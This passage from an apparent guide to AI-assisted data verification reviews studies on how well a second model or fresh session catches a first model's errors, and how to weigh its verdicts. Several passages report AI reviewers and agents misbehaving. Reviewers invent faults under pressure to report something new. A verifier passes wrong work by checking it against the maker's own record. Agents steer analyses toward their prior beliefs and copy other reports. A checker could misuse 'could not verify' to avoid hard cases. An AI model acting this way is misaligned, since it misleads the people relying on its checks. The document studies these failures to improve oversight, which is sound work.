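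A different model often doesn't share the first model's consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. They measured something different from Kim and colleagues, whose results this seems to contradict. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model answered correctly. Llama was five times as large as Qwen and presumably knew more of the answers. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no answer options, and an error counted as shared only if Llama repeated it consistently.

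The 9.6% figure is closer to what a team needs to know, which is the chance that the checker repeats a maker's error. However, it comes from one pair of old models, and the correlations Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that the errors of today's leading models may overlap more.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a second model's internal activity could help detect errors by Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how often a detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 50% is chance. The score was 82.5% using only Qwen2.5-7B's own activity. Adding a small Llama model's activity raised it to 84.5%, and adding a large one's raised it to 87.9%. With a large Qwen model the score was 86.9%, so in this test the second model's size mattered more than whether it came from another series.

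There is little evidence from data analysis. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) had four models write database queries for questions about published statistics. When a query missed a category that the question asked for, the model had usually filtered on a wrong code rather than omitted the filter, and the models made these mistakes on the same questions. Failing on the same questions raises *r*, but two agents that choose different wrong codes will usually get different numbers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 numeric forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That correlation is based on the size and direction of errors, so it can't be used in the formula above. Forecasters also share errors when an event surprises everyone, which has no equivalent in counting last month's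 orders.

### What a fresh context removes

A team that has only one model can still run the check in a new session. The best argument for this comes from the self-correction blind spot, a term from Tsui (2025), *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui took a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, and put it either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Everything else stayed the same. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it has the necessary knowledge and fails to use it. The blind spot is the proportion by which accuracy falls:

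blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, which confirms that the models could often find the error but did not start looking for it.

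Two other results make this less important in practice. Models trained to reason before they answer had a small or even negative blind spot, and leading models now generally work this way. The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When models were shown real errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as somebody else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so a fresh context helps but still leaves most of these errors undetected.

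Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested reviews in fresh sessions on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song scored the same model's reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that matched a planted error. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh one. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting a new session.

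Repeating a review can make it worse, even in fresh sessions. In Song (2026), *More Rounds, More Noise*, a reviewer examined each item, asked questions, received answers and reviewed the item again. The share of planted errors found rose from 53% to 61%, but false positives rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per item, and the F1 score fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. (These scores are higher than those in the first experiment because the matching program was more lenient.) Two reviews without questions found 62% of the errors but had an F1 score of 26.3%. Song attributes the decline to reviewers inventing faults when they have found the obvious ones but must still report something new. Some reviewers also began criticising the answers to their questions instead of the work.

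The scoring exaggerates the decline somewhat, because it penalises a reviewer for reporting the same error twice. Without repeats, the share of objections that matched a planted error still falls, from about 34% for one review to 24% for two separate reviews. Song's later paper says the extra rounds did not improve the share of errors found, but the original figures show an increase of eight percentage points. The extra rounds also produced many more false alarms. A checker who recomputes a number may produce fewer, because recomputing returns a value instead of a list of objections.

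### Song's test of a second model

Song later used the same 30 items and 150 planted errors to test whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. The experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* had ten review conditions with 90 sessions each. Four conditions used Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the items, and six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program matched the objections to the planted errors.

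The main comparison gave each team two reviews. All the reviewers worked in fresh sessions and saw only the finished item.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22. But GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews together. So Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, on the 29 items for which no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment supports adding a strong second model but does not show that the benefit comes from the model being different.

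Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors. Of 150 errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. From these counts, the correlation between their misses is about 0.31. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, found 20% of the planted errors per session, compared with 27% for Claude in a fresh session. Its F1 score was 24.0%, compared with Claude's 28.6%. Gemini's score rose to 27.0% when it did not see the original request, but this was still no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session. A different model adds little if it misses most errors, which is a risk for anyone who tries a cheaper reviewer to save money, as Anthropic's data team did.

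The best reviewer also varied with the material. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Reviewers from other companies also raised false objections that came from their own training. These made up about 9% of their false positives, and most claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A data checker could similarly reject a query because it uses a database function newer than the checker's training data.

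The records of the Claude reviews are a serious weakness. An AI session transcribed all 360 of them into files without keeping the raw output, and in several runs all 30 files had the same timestamp. In one run, in which Claude reviewed its own work in the original session, 92% of the objections appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that these objections were real model output and excluded the run. The earlier work had concluded that a review in a fresh session significantly beats a single review in the original session, but without this run the difference is no longer significant. Song calls the remaining Claude records "unverified rather than known to be clean".

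Other details could favour the mixed pair. In the run behind the main comparison, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, but the matching program compared key words with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct objections by Claude. That run was also one of the more favourable to the mixed pair. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, the mixed pairs gained only half a percentage point, which could be chance.

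In two of Song's side studies, reviewers had to identify abnormal prices in agricultural auctions and date recessions from economic statistics. Every reviewer got every scored case right, so these studies cannot show whether a second model helps with harder numerical work.

### A different method or different data

A team can also keep the same model and change how it checks the numbers, but rewording the instructions is probably not enough. On the main benchmark in Hossain and colleagues' study, judges given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style.

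*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that pairs of formal specifications shared the same error a little less often when they were written in two different languages. Models produced these specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, from programming tasks. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. A data team could similarly have the maker write SQL and the checker write Python. Any benefit would probably be limited to mistakes in expressing the calculation, since both programs would still depend on how the model read the question.

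A different data source exposes errors that none of these changes can. In the order-value example, the payment processor's records would show 960 payments instead of 1,000, because no customer paid twice for a duplicated order. This works only if the second source is separate, since a dashboard that takes its figures from the faulty order table would repeat the table's errors.

Separate sources rarely match exactly. A payment processor may record a payment a day after the order, deduct fees, or leave out orders paid for with gift cards. The checker has to allow for these differences before it treats a mismatch as an error, and even then someone may have to decide which source fits the claim.

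## From the checker's verdict to a decision

After the check, someone has to decide what to do with the number. That depends on how far they can trust a flag (a rejection) or a pass, who is right when the maker and checker both defend their results, and how to treat a number the checker could not test.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

If 5% of 1,000 numbers are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of the wrong numbers and rejects 10% of the right ones will flag 45 of the 50 wrong numbers and 95 of the 950 right ones. Of its 140 flags, 45 (32%) are real errors, so a flag from this fairly good checker is more likely to be a false alarm than an error. It passes 860 numbers, of which 5 are wrong, so a pass cuts the chance of an error from 5% to 0.6%.

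Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result as odds:

odds that a flagged number is wrong = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *m*)/*f*.

As before, *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The first fraction gives the odds before the check, here 1 to 19. The second is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is *m*/(1 − *f*), here 1/9, so the odds fall to 1 to 171.

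The likelihood ratio describes the checker, and the starting odds describe the maker. With the same checker, a better maker therefore makes each flag less informative:

| Wrong before the check | Flags per 1,000 numbers | Real errors among the flags | Wrong numbers among the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 180 (69%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| 10% | 180 | 90 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |
| 5% | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) |
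| 2% | 116 | 18 (16%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |
| 1% | 108 | 9 (8%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |

If a checker catches 90% of errors and rejects 10% of right numbers, cutting the maker's error rate from 10% to 1% reduces the errors it catches in 1,000 numbers from 90 to 9 but raises its false alarms from 90 to 99. People who find that 11 out of 12 flags are false may stop investigating them. When 2% of the numbers are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of errors can reject at most 1.8% of right numbers if half of its flags are to be real. The best of Mahmud's hardware reviewers came close to that rate, and the worst rejected 59% of correct designs.

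The table assumes that the checker stays equally good at catching errors. But a stronger maker's mistakes may be harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found, which would make passes somewhat less reliable than the table shows.

### Citation checkers at a 2% base rate

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented or inaccurate references. More than half of the citations in its main test set were false, far more than in real papers, so it also calculated how often each tool's flags would be correct if only 2% were false. The 2% rate is an assumption, because published audits mostly count affected papers rather than false citations. The last column below is calculated from the first two in the same way.

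| Checker | False citations flagged | Correct citations flagged | Flags that are real, at 2% | Passes that are wrong, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| Identifier lookup | 22% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

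Even the best tool, a rule-based program called bibtex-updater, raised about three false alarms for every real error. The researchers developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit. The AI models tested are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better.

The reliability of a checker's flags depends on how many errors it catches as well as how rarely it raises false alarms. The identifier lookup, which only tests whether a paper's permanent identifier exists, rejected the fewest correct citations, but it caught so few false ones that its flags were less reliable than those of Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini's flags were more reliable than Claude's, but Gemini missed half the errors, so its pass reduced the chance of a false citation only from 2% to 1.1%. A team that mainly wants to trust the citations that pass would choose Claude, and one with little time to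 investigate flags would choose Gemini.

These rates also depend on the prompt. In a smaller test, rewording it changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. A published rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the checker with the prompt it will be given in practice.

### Requiring several sources to agree

Some of the AI models could search databases of publications, and they tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. But real papers are often missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect by searching three databases for every title with a fixed program and applying different rules to the same results:

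| Rule for raising a flag | False citations flagged | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Most databases lack the title | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three databases lack the title | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Requiring all three to agree cut false alarms by a factor of about 15 but also lost most of the detections. A rule based on missing titles can't catch a citation with the right title and the wrong authors, because every database has a record of that title. Bibtex-updater also looks for records that contradict the citation, so it keeps false alarms low and still catches 82% of the errors.

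The distinction between a missing record and a contradictory one also applies to company data. A payment processor may have no record of an order paid for with a gift card, but if it lists an order at $30 and the maker's table lists the same order at $300, one of them is wrong. A checker can reasonably flag the contradiction at once and wait for a second source before flagging the missing record.

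### Which flags are more often false

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They ran a dozen AI reviewers on the altered copies and on clean ones, then had other models and programs judge the problems flagged in the clean copies. Among reviewers built on leading models, 3% of flags about general issues, such as a contradiction between abstract and main text, were clearly false. For flags about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

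These percentages are shares of flags, so they can't be used as *f* in the formula above. A "clean" preprint may also contain mistakes by its authors, which helps explain why most reviewers had fewer than 10% false flags overall. The verdicts on the flags are uncertain too, because the models that judged general issues agreed only weakly with one another, and the tool that judged mathematics flags was a component of Skepthical, one of the reviewers in the test.

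A pass is also stronger evidence against some types of error than others. The best reviewers found 91% of the planted numerical errors in each field, but at most 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning. When such a reviewer raises no objection, readers have more reason to trust the paper's arithmetic than its account of other people's work.

More detailed instructions sometimes reduced false flags without lowering the detection rate. In astrophysics, a short prompt naming four kinds of error raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate from 37% to 53%, but its share of false flags rose from 1% to 19%. A longer prompt, with nearly 6,000 words of instructions on how to look for the errors, gave the same detection rate with 5% false flags. In machine learning, the longer prompt raised the detection rate further but did not reduce the share of false flags.

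If a data team records each objection and what the investigation found, it can measure how reliable each type of objection is. If 18 of the last 20 objections about duplicate rows were right, but only 2 of the last 20 about metric definitions were, the team has reason to treat the two types differently.

The team should also read the apparent false alarms before counting them against the checker. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted one false fact in the source passages for each question, had models answer from them, and asked AI judges to compare the answers with the original passages. If a judge flagged an answer that avoided the planted fact, the flag counted as a false alarm. People reviewed 25 such cases and found no genuine false alarms. Most of the answers contained another real error, and the remaining cases were mislabelled or unclear. The sample was not random,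 so it gives no general rate, but it shows how a test with planted errors can understate a checker's accuracy.

### Settling a disagreement

Suppose a data agent reports that customers returned 4% of an online shop's June orders, and a checker recomputes the rate as 6%. Each lists its intermediate results, starting from the raw data:

| Step | Maker | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Orders placed in June | 10,000 | 10,000 |
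| Orders after exclusions | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Returns | 400 | 540 |
| Return rate | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The derivations differ at the second step, where the checker removed 1,000 orders that customers had cancelled before shipping. The written claim is about shipped orders, so the maker made an error by keeping the cancelled ones. It removes them and reruns the calculation, which gives 400 / 9,000, or 4.4%.

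The maker and the checker still disagree about returns. The maker counted parcels that came back during June, whereas the checker counted everything customers have so far sent back from June's orders. The company's definition of the return rate allows either reading. A third calculation would not help, because it would have to adopt one of the two readings. The person responsible for the metric should receive both figures, 4.4% and 6.0%, with a sentence explaining the difference. That person's choice should then go into the written definition so that the question does not come up again next month.

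Starting with the earliest difference makes sense because it carries into every later step. Rerunning after each correction also matters because one difference can hide another. If the derivations are long, the two sides can compare results at the midpoint and keep halving the section that contains the first difference, which takes at most four comparisons for ten steps. They should compare lists of order numbers rather than totals, because two mistakes can cancel in a total.

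A difference between the two sides is an error if either one contradicts the written claim, the metric's definition or the records. If neither does, the two sides are using different definitions. Reruns need a limit, such as VADE's two repair attempts. After that, the case goes to a person, along with whatever remains unexplained.

### When competent analysts get different numbers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The typical agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while the typical agent that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both results can be right, because the dollar value of trading also depends on the fund's price.

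That one choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same definition it spanned at most 0.25. Settling one word in the question would have removed nearly all of the disagreement, though a person who knew only that the agents disagreed might have suspected widespread mistakes. Single choices explained less of the variation on other questions, and for market efficiency none explained more than 17%.

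Human experts also disagree in this way. Gao and Xiao cite an experiment in which 73 research teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. In another experiment, results from 164 finance teams varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

Reviewing such analyses may not reveal which one to use. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents reached different, often opposing, conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Human experts examined a sample of 40 and passed 31 by majority. The reviewers read summaries rather than code, so they could have missed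 programming mistakes, and the experts often disagreed with one another. A pass also meant only that the method was defensible, which can be true of two analyses with opposite results.

The agents' results influenced their choices. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results, but the gap between their results widened as they saw more results and chose what to try next. It widened again when they selected a model to report. Whoever chooses a definition should therefore do so before seeing which number it produces. In the return-rate example, the person responsible could choose between the two ways of counting returns before seeing 4.4% and 6.0%.

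Gao and Xiao built this order into a system that tests published findings. One agent lists the possible analytical choices, and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone calculates an estimate. Across ten papers, it rated 1,857 options and rejected 281. The system then runs combinations of the acceptable choices and reports how often the original conclusion holds. One paper's conclusion depended on how the outcome was defined. It held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition and in 2% of those that used an alternative.

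Having the maker and checker talk until they agree is a poor way to reach a decision. In Gao and Xiao's first experiment, 42% of the agents changed their measure after written reviews by other AIs, but the spread of answers barely changed. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, the answers of those that settled on the same measure moved much closer together, mostly through copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

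### Why "could not verify" needs its own verdict

Sometimes the checker can't finish, for example because the returns table is offline, the records don't distinguish cancelled orders from shipped ones, or the query times out. An adversarial check starts by treating the number as "not shown", and in these cases the number stays that way. If the checker may only pass or reject, it has to call the number right or wrong without evidence.

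The choice can greatly affect a checker's measured performance. When Kim and colleagues counted the citations that bibtex-updater could not decide as passes, the program caught 82% of false citations and flagged 5% of correct ones. When they counted them as flags, it caught 99% and flagged 14%. So the program was undecided about roughly 17% of false citations and 9% of correct ones. If 2% of citations were false, an undecided verdict would raise the chance that a citation was false to only about 4%, so the verdict was weak evidence of an error. Similarly, most of the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracing program left uncertified were traceable.

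A failed search also differs from a search that finds nothing. During the HALLMARK tests, one publication database rejected every request made with the researchers' access key. A checker that treated these rejections as "no record found" would have flagged real papers. A data checker makes the same mistake if it treats a timed-out query as an empty result and reports that a customer has no orders.

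The third verdict lets a team spend further effort where it is needed. Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on 1,119 citations and sent only the 237 it had not settled to an AI model that could search for more evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the two stages together caught 99% of false citations and flagged 3.7% of correct ones. When the same model handled every citation and could call bibtex-updater as a tool, it flagged 43% of correct ones. The 99% catch rate is again an upper limit, because the benchmark and bibtex-updater were developed together.

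A checker could abuse the third verdict, "could not verify," by giving it to every difficult number. Any report of its error rates should therefore include the share of numbers on which it reached a decision. Each "could not verify" should also come with a note on what is missing, so that someone can, for example, restore access to a table or clarify a definition. Until then, a team might use the number in an internal discussion, labeled as unverified, but keep it out of a financial statement.

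### Letting fixed code compute the verdict

An AI checker may run the right tests and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models choose and carry out the checks, but a fixed program computes the verdict.

One model breaks the maker's work into separate claims before any check runs. A second lists what a correct result must satisfy, using the original task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the maker's answer, so the maker can't persuade it to accept an easier task. A third model looks for gaps in this list and for requirements that would reject correct work. Other models then propose a test for each requirement, run it, and review whether the test was adequate and the evidence supports its result. The program combines the reviewed results by these rules:

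| Verdict | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement held on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every requirement held, but some of the evidence was limited |
| Partial | Everything the system could check held, but at least one check was impossible |
| Unverified | A check did not complete, or all the evidence came from the maker's own record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence contradicted an essential requirement |

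The requirements for the return rate might be that every order dates from June, no order appears twice, cancelled orders are excluded, and the returns match the warehouse's records. If the first three hold but the warehouse records are unavailable, the verdict is "partial", regardless of the models' confidence in the rate.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of computer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On 36 tasks, the five attempts included both successes and failures. The system ranked a successful attempt first, or tied for first, on 30 of these tasks. When the same AI model scored the attempts instead, it did so on 24. Counting ties may favour a system that uses only a few grades. In a separate experiment, an agent solved 73 of 87 tasks when the system checked its claims as it worked, and 63 without these checks.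 Each version ran only once per task, and neither experiment tested numbers from a company database.

Zubeldia and colleagues divide the work similarly in Skepthical. Two models from different companies extract numerical statements from a paper, and a program keeps those they agree on. A third model rereads each passage without seeing the extracted number. Fixed functions then do the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total. In the astrophysics papers, this component identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical's full review found. It missed the other 9 because the models had not selected those statements for checking.

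Fixed code can't correct a badly chosen test either. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the maker had to find the fifth most similar document to a query and got it wrong. The verifier compared the answer with the maker's own recorded ranking, found a match, and returned "verified". The program withholds a pass only when all the evidence comes from the maker's record, so a single outside check lifts that restriction. A stronger model in the verifying roles set requirements only about what the record and the file contained, not about whether the ranking was right. Everything it could check held, but one item in the record was unavailable, so the verdict became "partial". In a database repair task, both models accepted a wrong result after using the maker's repaired database as the standard.

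## Errors that get past both maker and checker

If the maker and the checker use the same wrong definition of a number, or the same faulty records, their results agree and neither has a reason to object. Other errors get past both because the number is right, but the report omits relevant information or includes a wrong conclusion based on the number.

### Correct calculations of the wrong quantity

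In the order-value example, the checker removed the duplicate orders and got an average of $50 before refunds. Suppose the shop refunded $4,800 of the $48,000 in sales. The average after refunds is

($48,000 − $4,800) / 960 = $45.

If a manager wants to know how much the shop keeps from each order, $50 is the wrong figure to report. But the written claim specifies sales before refunds, so the maker and the checker will both calculate $50 however carefully they work. The mistake is in the claim, and someone who knows what the manager needs has to read it to spot the problem.

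Two definitions can also give the same number for months before they differ. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies queries that stay in use after a company changes a definition. Suppose a company used to subtract each refund from the month it paid the money back, and now subtracts it from the month of the original sale. Until a customer returns a January purchase in February, the old query still gives the right figure for January under the new definition. A checker who recomputes January's figure before then will find no difference.

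The researchers tested queries against definitions that differed in how they treated refunds, tax, eligible customers or exchange rates. In 144 pairings, the query did not follow the definition, yet in 63 of these (44%) it returned the right number on the current data. To expose these mismatches, the researchers ran the queries on small invented databases in which the definitions give different results, such as one with a February refund for a January sale. Eight databases per query exposed 137 of the 144 mismatches and rejected none of the 36 pairings in which the query matched its definition. A data checker can similarly add an invented refund to a copy of the order table and see whether the average changes as the definition requires. The researchers designed the databases and definitions themselves, so the method may catch fewer errors on a real company's tables. It also assumes the approved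 definition is correct, so it would pass the $50 average.

Sometimes a definition is incomplete, and the maker and checker each fill the gap without saying so. *GROUND* (2026), a paper about a data agent of that name, describes three questions that left out the reporting year. The reference answers used 2025, while the agent used the year to date. The mismatch revealed the gap. If both had used the year to date, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to ask which period was meant.

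Asking an AI model to supply the definitions can make results worse. Anthropic's data team had a model generate metric definitions from raw tables and past queries. The definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities the team wanted to remove, and the team's agent did worse with them than with a smaller set curated by people. The team recommends letting Claude draft the documentation but making a person responsible for each definition.

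### Faulty and missing records

Recomputing a total can't recover an order that never reached the database. If the shop's mobile app stops sending orders on 29 May, the maker and the checker both miss three days of app sales, so their totals still match. Similarly, two analysts counting OpenAI's incomplete usage records would have found the same false dip.

A field can also be accurate but cover less than its name suggests. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice agents on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. In three of the tasks, the agent had to tell the caller that an instalment on a payment plan was overdue. The account tool reported arrears of zero because it counted only unpaid bills, and the overdue instalment appeared in a different tool. The agents repeated the zero, and none of the 14 completed any of these three tasks.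 A second agent that looked up the same field would have confirmed the answer.

The reference a team checks against may contain errors. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents that build data tables, found that some correct answers had been marked wrong because the reference tables contained duplicate rows. A company that compares its agent's figures with an approved dashboard could likewise reject a correct total, or approve a wrong one that repeats the dashboard's mistake.

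Anthropic's team recommends testing whether each field is up to date, complete and free of anomalies. In the mobile app example, a daily count of orders by channel would show three days with no app orders. Comparing a table with its own history exposes a sudden gap but not a permanent one. If a shop in Leeds has never sent its sales to the database, every month looks normal, and the checker needs an outside source, such as bank deposits, to notice the missing sales.

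### Missing caveats

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, and a checker who tests each sentence separately will find nothing to reject. For example, "The average order was worth $50 in May" may be correct for the recorded orders, but the reader also needs to know that three days of app orders are missing.

People and AI models both find omissions hard to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

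| Planted fault | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Even sound explanations drew objections from 15.5% of readers, and a missing step raised that rate by only about 24 percentage points. Six AI models given the same task found 30% to 68% of the omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Repeating the test helped little. When the researchers ran it five times on each of 50 explanations with a missing step, the omission went unnoticed all five times in 58% of them.

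Some readers may have thought the missing steps too obvious to mention, and moral reasoning is very different from sales reporting. But in both, omissions are probably harder to catch than contradictions because the reader has to know what should have been there, not just compare what is on the page. A written list of required statements gives the reader some of that knowledge. For a sales figure, it might include the period, the treatment of refunds, the rows excluded and any known gaps in the records.

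Leaving out the method can reverse the apparent result. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualisation to make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them got line charts of film budgets and takings that were almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used the mean for each year in one and the total in the other. The total can rise while the mean falls if studios release more films with smaller budgets. A checker who recomputed either chart by the same method would have confirmed it, so the label has to state the method.

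### Correct numbers and unsupported conclusions

Suppose the shop introduces free delivery in June, and its average order value rises from $50 to $55. The data agent reports both numbers correctly and adds that free delivery made customers spend more. But the shop also stopped selling phone accessories that month. In May, 120 of its 960 orders were for accessories and averaged $15. Without them, May's average would have been

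($48,000 − 120 × $15) / (960 − 120) = $46,200 / 840 = $55.

If June's 840 orders also brought in $46,200, total sales fell by $1,800 and the average rose only because the cheapest orders disappeared. A checker who received only the two averages would correctly approve them, and the false explanation would go into the report next to a verified number.

An explanation of a number is a separate claim from the number and needs its own check. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a method in which reviewers assess an agent's queries and data sources separately from its interpretation of the results. Unsupported causal claims count as faults in the interpretation.

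A conclusion can go beyond its evidence even if it doesn't mention a cause. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which a sports drink improved the performance of trained athletes, followed by a claim that the drink helps adults who do not exercise regularly. The trial did not include those adults, so the right response is to withhold judgement. The paper also warns about study duration and proxy outcomes, which are measures that stand in for the thing of interest. A business report makes similar mistakes if it treats one good week as a lasting improvement or ad clicks as sales.

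### What survives an attempt at refutation

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes which errors an adversarial check would miss. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory about incentives for honest grading, a model from OpenAI tried to refute them, and Koren judged the objections. The OpenAI model exposed three false claims, including one that a property held in every sample when it held only on average.

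Koren names two kinds of error that would have passed. The first is a correlated error, where both models accept the same false step and neither flags it. The second can occur when a simulation is run with a single random seed, the starting number that determines its random draws, and confirms a claim by luck. Checking a sales query on only one month has the same weakness, since that month may contain no refunds.

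Nobody can know how many errors get past both maker and checker. Koren could list only the mistakes that somebody had caught, and points out that a clean record may result from weak checking as much as from good work. The study covers one problem and one pair of models, so it doesn't provide a catch rate either. A company can at least count the errors that are found later. Anthropic's data team tracks how often users object to an answer with phrases such as "that's the wrong table". This count is a minimum because it omits errors that users don't notice.

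### Fixed rules for known defects

An AI checker may overlook a defect that a simple rule would catch every time. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies AI agents that change computer network settings. The paper's system collects observations from the network's devices into a dossier, and a verifier decides whether the dossier shows that the change worked.

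The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, with one visible defect per version. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times. Both accepted every dossier, sound or altered. A rule-based program accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

The four defects have close equivalents in a sales report:

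| Defect in the dossier | Equivalent in a sales report | Rule that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated snapshot | A table copied before the last orders arrived | Compare the copy's time with the latest data load |
| Output from an undeclared command | A result from a query that the report does not list | Match each result to a listed query |
| An observation that a later one contradicts | A total that a later run has replaced | Compare the total with the most recent run |
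| A summary presented as raw device output | A dashboard figure labelled as raw data | Check the type of source |

The models gave the same verdict all three times on every dossier, so asking them again or treating their agreement as confirmation would only have made the wrong verdicts look more reliable. Larger models might do better. All 24 altered dossiers came from six network tasks.

The researchers wrote the program's rules for exactly these four defects, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Fixed rules are reliable only for defects that someone has thought to describe. The altered dossiers had already passed the system's ordinary fixed checks, which had no rule for any of the four defects. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their system can approve incomplete work if somebody leaves a requirement off its list.

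Deterministic checks should therefore test for known defects before an AI checker sees the number. In this network system, a model's approval cannot override a failed rule, so a number from an outdated table still fails even if the explanation for it is persuasive. The AI checker can then focus on questions that rules cannot settle, such as whether "customer" means what the manager intended. When an investigation finds a new kind of error, the team can often write a rule to catch it. After finding the 40 duplicate orders, for example, the shop can compare the number of rows with the number of distinct order numbers every month.

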